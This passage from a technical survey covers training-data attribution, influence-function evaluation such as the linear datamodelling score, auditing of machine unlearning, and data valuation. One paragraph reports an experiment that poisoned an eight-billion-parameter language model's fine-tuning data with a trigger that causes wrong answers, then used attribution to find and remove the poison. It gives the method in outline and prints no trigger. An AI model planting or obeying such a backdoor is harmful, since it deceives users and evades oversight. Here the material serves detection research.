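Li and colleagues measured this disagreement on their regularised logistic regression, which has a unique minimiser, and on a small convolutional network. They changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the resulting rankings of training examples using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. At $\tau = 0.408$ two rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and at zero they agree on half.

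| Part changed | Quantities compared | $\tau$, logistic regression | $\tau$, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best rival class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw class score (logit) | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Deletion and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
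| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The logistic regression has a unique minimiser, so non-uniqueness cannot explain any of the disagreement there, and a unique minimiser is not enough to make influence well defined. The near-zero agreement with deletion in the convolutional network is harder to interpret. It did not improve with a much smaller extra weight, although smaller weights agreed better with deletion in the logistic regression. Unstable re-optimisation of the network may therefore partly explain the low agreement.

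The loss and the log-odds of the correct label gave identical rankings because one always falls when the other rises, but the rankings can differ when each is averaged over seeds. Suppose two runs have log-odds of 0 and 4 after example A is deleted, and both have 1.9 after B is deleted. The average log-odds are higher without A (2 against 1.9), but so is the average loss (0.36 against 0.14). Deleting B therefore hurts the model more by average log-odds, while deleting A hurts it more by average loss.

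In practice, attribution results also depend on which behaviour is traced. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned to teach it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They then used TracIn to rank the training examples and find the poisoned ones. Its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one, was 0.48 when they traced the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when they traced the score of the answer. Removing the top tenth of examples in the second ranking and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%. This is good evidence that the removed examples as a group caused the behaviour, but not that each example's score was accurate.

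### The linear datamodelling score

The usual test of attribution methods is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. It tests whether influence scores predict the results of training on different subsets of the data:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, usually half the dataset each.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their measurements on the query.
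3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it, with signs chosen so that a positive score means that including the example raises the measurement.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ averages, and average this over many queries.

Random halves differ in thousands of examples, so their effects are much easier to detect than the effect of a single deletion. The same trained models can also be reused for every query and every attribution method. The test still requires a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used it to evaluate the ASTRA solver, and for their GPT-2 experiment alone they drew 100 subsets and fine-tuned 1,000 models.

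Averaging over seeds reduces the noise but does not remove it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much the remaining noise lowers the score. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the expected measurement across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between seeds on the same subset. With $R$ seeds per subset, the averages have variance $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise is independent of the predictions, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, and the correlation falls from its noise-free value $\rho$ to

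$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the rank correlation behaves similarly. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the highest correlation a perfect method could achieve. The table uses the median noise ratios Vary and colleagues measured.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
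|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds would thus be 0.65 without noise. The two language models were probably less noisy partly because every run started from the same pretrained checkpoint, while each ResNet was trained from scratch.

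Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise by averaging the variance between seeds over all subsets. The correction then subtracts the noise's share from the variance of the per-subset averages. On CIFAR-10, this left less bias than simply averaging 20 seeds, and it reproduced the usual five-seed scores with a fifth to a half of the training runs. Using too few subsets also biases the rank correlation. If the data are roughly normal, the formula that Vary and colleagues use implies that a true score of 0.5 would come out about 0.005 too low with 100 subsets and 0.04 too low with 10.

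Even after correcting for variation between seeds, a low score can reflect estimation error or a mismatch between what the method estimates and what the LDS tests. ASTRA raised scores by solving the same equations more accurately, so part of the earlier shortfall was estimation error. The rest may be due to the mismatch, since an influence function estimates the effect of a small change to the full dataset, while the LDS tests predictions about removing half of it. For someone who wants to explain one particular model, the correction also removes part of what they want to explain, because the seed affects how that model turned out.

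A high LDS also has limits as evidence for an attribution method. Multiplying every influence score by 100 leaves the ranks unchanged, so the LDS does not test whether the predicted effects have the right size. Averaging over seeds hides changes in the spread of results, which the distributional influence of Mlodozeniec and colleagues would detect. Because the LDS tests only sums of individual influence scores, it can miss interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different functions of the training subset can share the same individual scores.

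In the earlier example, a query's output was 1 if training included at least one of two identical images, and each image had a coefficient of about 0.5. The coefficients would be the same if the output were 1 only when training included both. In both cases, the summed coefficients have a correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs. But deleting one image from the full data has no effect in the first case and lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the second.

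### Searching for text that a model needed

Another test checks whether influence scores identify the text a model learned something from. It uses pairs of GPT-2-type models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular construction or fact. The test queries are those that only the full-corpus model got right. The corpora had between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders.

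Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked a sample of five million training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the removed construction. The table gives the best result among three influence methods for models trained on the largest corpus of each kind.

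| Removed property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | up to 86% |
| Negative polarity items, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Questions of the "Which girls ran?" type | up to 51% |
| Reflexives, such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on grammar, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was the best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the rest. Its success with reflexives is unsurprising if the two sentences in a pair differ only in words such as "himself" and "herself".

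A high-scoring sentence that lacks the removed property may still be a correct result. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The model may have learned from the sentences that mention one entity, or K-FAC may have ranked them highly because they share a name with the query. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody retrained the model with only the high-scoring sentences removed.

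The experiment used one seed per setting, which matters most for the results on facts. On the general corpus, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on 601 facts from 18.8% to 15.1%, a net loss of about 22 facts. But the filtered model got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, so it must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Differences in data order could also cause both gains and losses, so some of the 52 losses may not be due to the missing sentences. Training two models on the full corpus in different orders would show how many gains and losses to expect by chance.

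### Parameters cannot prove deletion

Companies may need machine unlearning when someone exercises a legal right to have their data erased. Retraining without those data achieves this but takes a lot of compute. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing parameters, and researchers have often judged them by how close the result is to a retrained model.

The two-weight model, with inputs $(1,0)$ for $a$ and $(1,1)$ for $b$, shows the problem with this criterion. Training on both examples ends at the weights $(1,1)$. Training on $a$ alone also ends there if the second weight starts at 1, so someone with only the weights cannot tell whether $b$ was in the data.

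Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training a deep network on different datasets can lead to the same parameters. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and correctly say that training without the deleted example could have produced it. A log of the training run doesn't prove deletion either. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient, so a dishonest company might be able to list other data at the steps that used the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that an outside auditor must be able to check that the company carried out that procedure.

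Later papers dispute how easily a company could falsify such a log. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, report that Baluta and colleagues found exact forgery unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training, and that Suliman and colleagues found that the errors in forged batches exceed ordinary training noise. Dixit and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that if the gradient of a substitute for a deleted example must match to within $\epsilon$, the volume of suitable inputs shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ counts the directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. With $d - r = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that factor is $10^{-100}$.

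A random input will therefore almost never work, and a substitute found by deliberate search may look unusual enough for an auditor to notice. The result offers less protection when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example, because the copy is an ordinary-looking substitute. None of these replies shows that parameters alone can prove deletion, but they make auditing, which Thudi and colleagues called for, more promising. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops one form of audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a computation without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known kinds of forgery.

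### What an unlearned model should match

Standard definitions compare two random procedures instead of two models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) discusses the usual version, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. Let $U$ be the model that unlearning the examples $F$ returns and $V$ the model that retraining on $D \setminus F$ returns, both random. For every set $W$ of possible models, the definition requires

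$$P(U \in W) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(V \in W) + \delta,$$

and the same with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. *Position* (2026) allows the comparison to use either the parameters or the model's behaviour.

In the two-weight model with random starting weights, the second weight keeps its starting value after retraining without $b$. Leaving the weights at $(1,1)$ fails the definition because it gives one possible retrained model but the wrong distribution. Replacing the second weight with a fresh draw from its starting distribution satisfies the definition exactly.

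An unlearned model may still handle the deleted examples correctly, because a retrained model might too. Matching a retrained model's outputs may not be enough to show deletion. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that unlearned models can pass output tests while their internal representations differ from those of retrained models.

Checking a distribution requires more than one retrained model. In a study of planted facts, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) rebuilt its retrained reference models from independent draws. At the 90th percentile, this changed the result for a fact by 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The test can't distinguish an unlearned model within that range from a retrained one, and with a range this wide it could miss a modest remaining effect of the deleted text.

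The original model's training history can also affect whether unlearning matches retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models trained on the same data in different orders. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be removed. Along a direction where that loss has curvature $c$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference between the models by $1 + \eta c$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, the difference grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end close to the same retrained model. The paper's theorem does not rule out that each could end close to a separate target, such as a repeat of its own training run without the data.

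### Unlearning when the model already fits the remaining data

Influence functions fail on an interpolating model because its loss gradients are zero, and some unlearning methods fail for the same reason. Block and colleagues prove that any unlearning method whose update consists of loss gradients leaves such a model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

Their alternative uses gradients of the model's outputs, which need not be zero. It looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes the parameters smaller without changing the predictions on the retained data, to first order:

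$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \theta^* + \Delta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla F(x_i; \theta^*)^\top \Delta = 0 \text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

When the method deletes $b$ from the two-weight model, the constraint from $a$ fixes the first weight, and the smallest value of the second is 0. This gives $(1, 0)$, the same solution that training on $a$ alone reaches starting from zero weights. For linear models the method always gives the smallest weights that fit the retained data. For deep networks the constraint is only an approximation, so the full algorithm also limits the size of $\Delta$ and alternates these updates with ordinary training on the retained data.

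In one experiment, Block and colleagues fitted a small network to a sine curve and to extra points that distorted it, then tried to unlearn the extra points. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve.

| Passes through the data | Output-gradient method | Further training on retained data | Gradient ascent on deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
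| 10 | 1.89 | 3.38 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.85 | 27.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.58 | 1,700 |

Further training left the model near the distorted fit, as one would expect from a warm start, and gradient ascent ruined the model. The output-gradient method did best, but its error of 0.84 is still large for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1. The test also measured distance from the true curve, which even a retrained network might not match exactly.

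The smallest-weights target can conflict with the distributional definition. If the second weight starts at random, $(1,0)$ is a single fixed point, just as $(1,1)$ is, so it does not match the distribution of retrained models. Its advantage is that it does not depend on $b$. A company that claims deletion therefore has to state which target it used.

### Noise in the value of data

Data valuation scores each training example by its contribution to a model's overall performance, for instance to decide what to pay for the example. Let $U(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$. The leave-one-out value of an example $z$ is $U(D) - U(D \setminus z)$. Random variation in training can easily change how examples rank by this value.

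Suppose that deleting example A lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and deleting B lowers it by 0.01, while accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With one training run on each reduced dataset, B appears more valuable than A 47% of the time. Averaging about 540 runs on each dataset reduces that to 5%.

Other measures average the gain from adding an example to many smaller sets. Data Shapley gives each size of set the same total weight. Data Banzhaf, which Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed in 2022, gives every set the same weight:

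$$\beta(z) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z} \big[U(S \cup z) - U(S)\big].$$

Equal weights spread the noise over as many training runs as possible. If a model is trained once on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten examples, and each accuracy has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in an example's value has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$ for leave-one-out, $0.22\sigma$ for Shapley and $0.06\sigma$ for Banzhaf. This comparison is unfair to leave-one-out, which uses only 11 of the subsets. If all 1,024 runs were divided evenly among those 11, its noise would fall to about $0.15\sigma$.

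Wang and Jia also prove that, among measures whose weights depend only on the size of $S$, Banzhaf values tolerate the largest worst-case disturbance of $U$ before the ranking of two sufficiently different examples can reverse. Training a model on every subset is impossible for a real dataset, but one can estimate the values from random subsets and use each trained model for all the examples, as in *Datamodels*. The two approaches are closely related because the Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of $U$ over all subsets.

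The Banzhaf value is more stable, but it measures what an example adds to roughly half the data, because most subsets of a large dataset are about that size. If three identical examples are each enough to raise accuracy by one point, each has a leave-one-out value of 0, a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4 of the gain, which makes them awkward for dividing a payment. Like every measure based on $U$, they also depend on the training procedure.

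### What to report with an influence score

A report of an influence score should state how the counterfactual training selects its solution, including whether it starts from scratch or from the trained model, which optimiser it uses, when it stops, and what replaces the deleted example in its batches. If the target is local, such as the proximal Bregman response function, the report should also state the damping strength, because it is part of the target's definition.

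The report should also list which random choices were fixed and which varied, with their distributions, and state whether the score describes one model or an average over runs. It should specify the measured quantity just as precisely, since a loss, a logit and a margin can rank examples differently. Finally, it should separate the different parts of the uncertainty. The standard error measures how well the runs determine the average effect, the spread measures how much individual runs differ, and a comparison with retraining under the same specification tests how accurate the estimation method is.

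A report on deleting example $b$ could read: "We deleted $b$ and retrained by gradient descent to convergence, from standard normal starting weights. Over 100 runs, the prediction for $(0,1)$ changed by −1.0 on average, with a standard error of 0.1. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0." Without the last sentence, a reader would not know that deleting $b$ raises the prediction in about one run in six.
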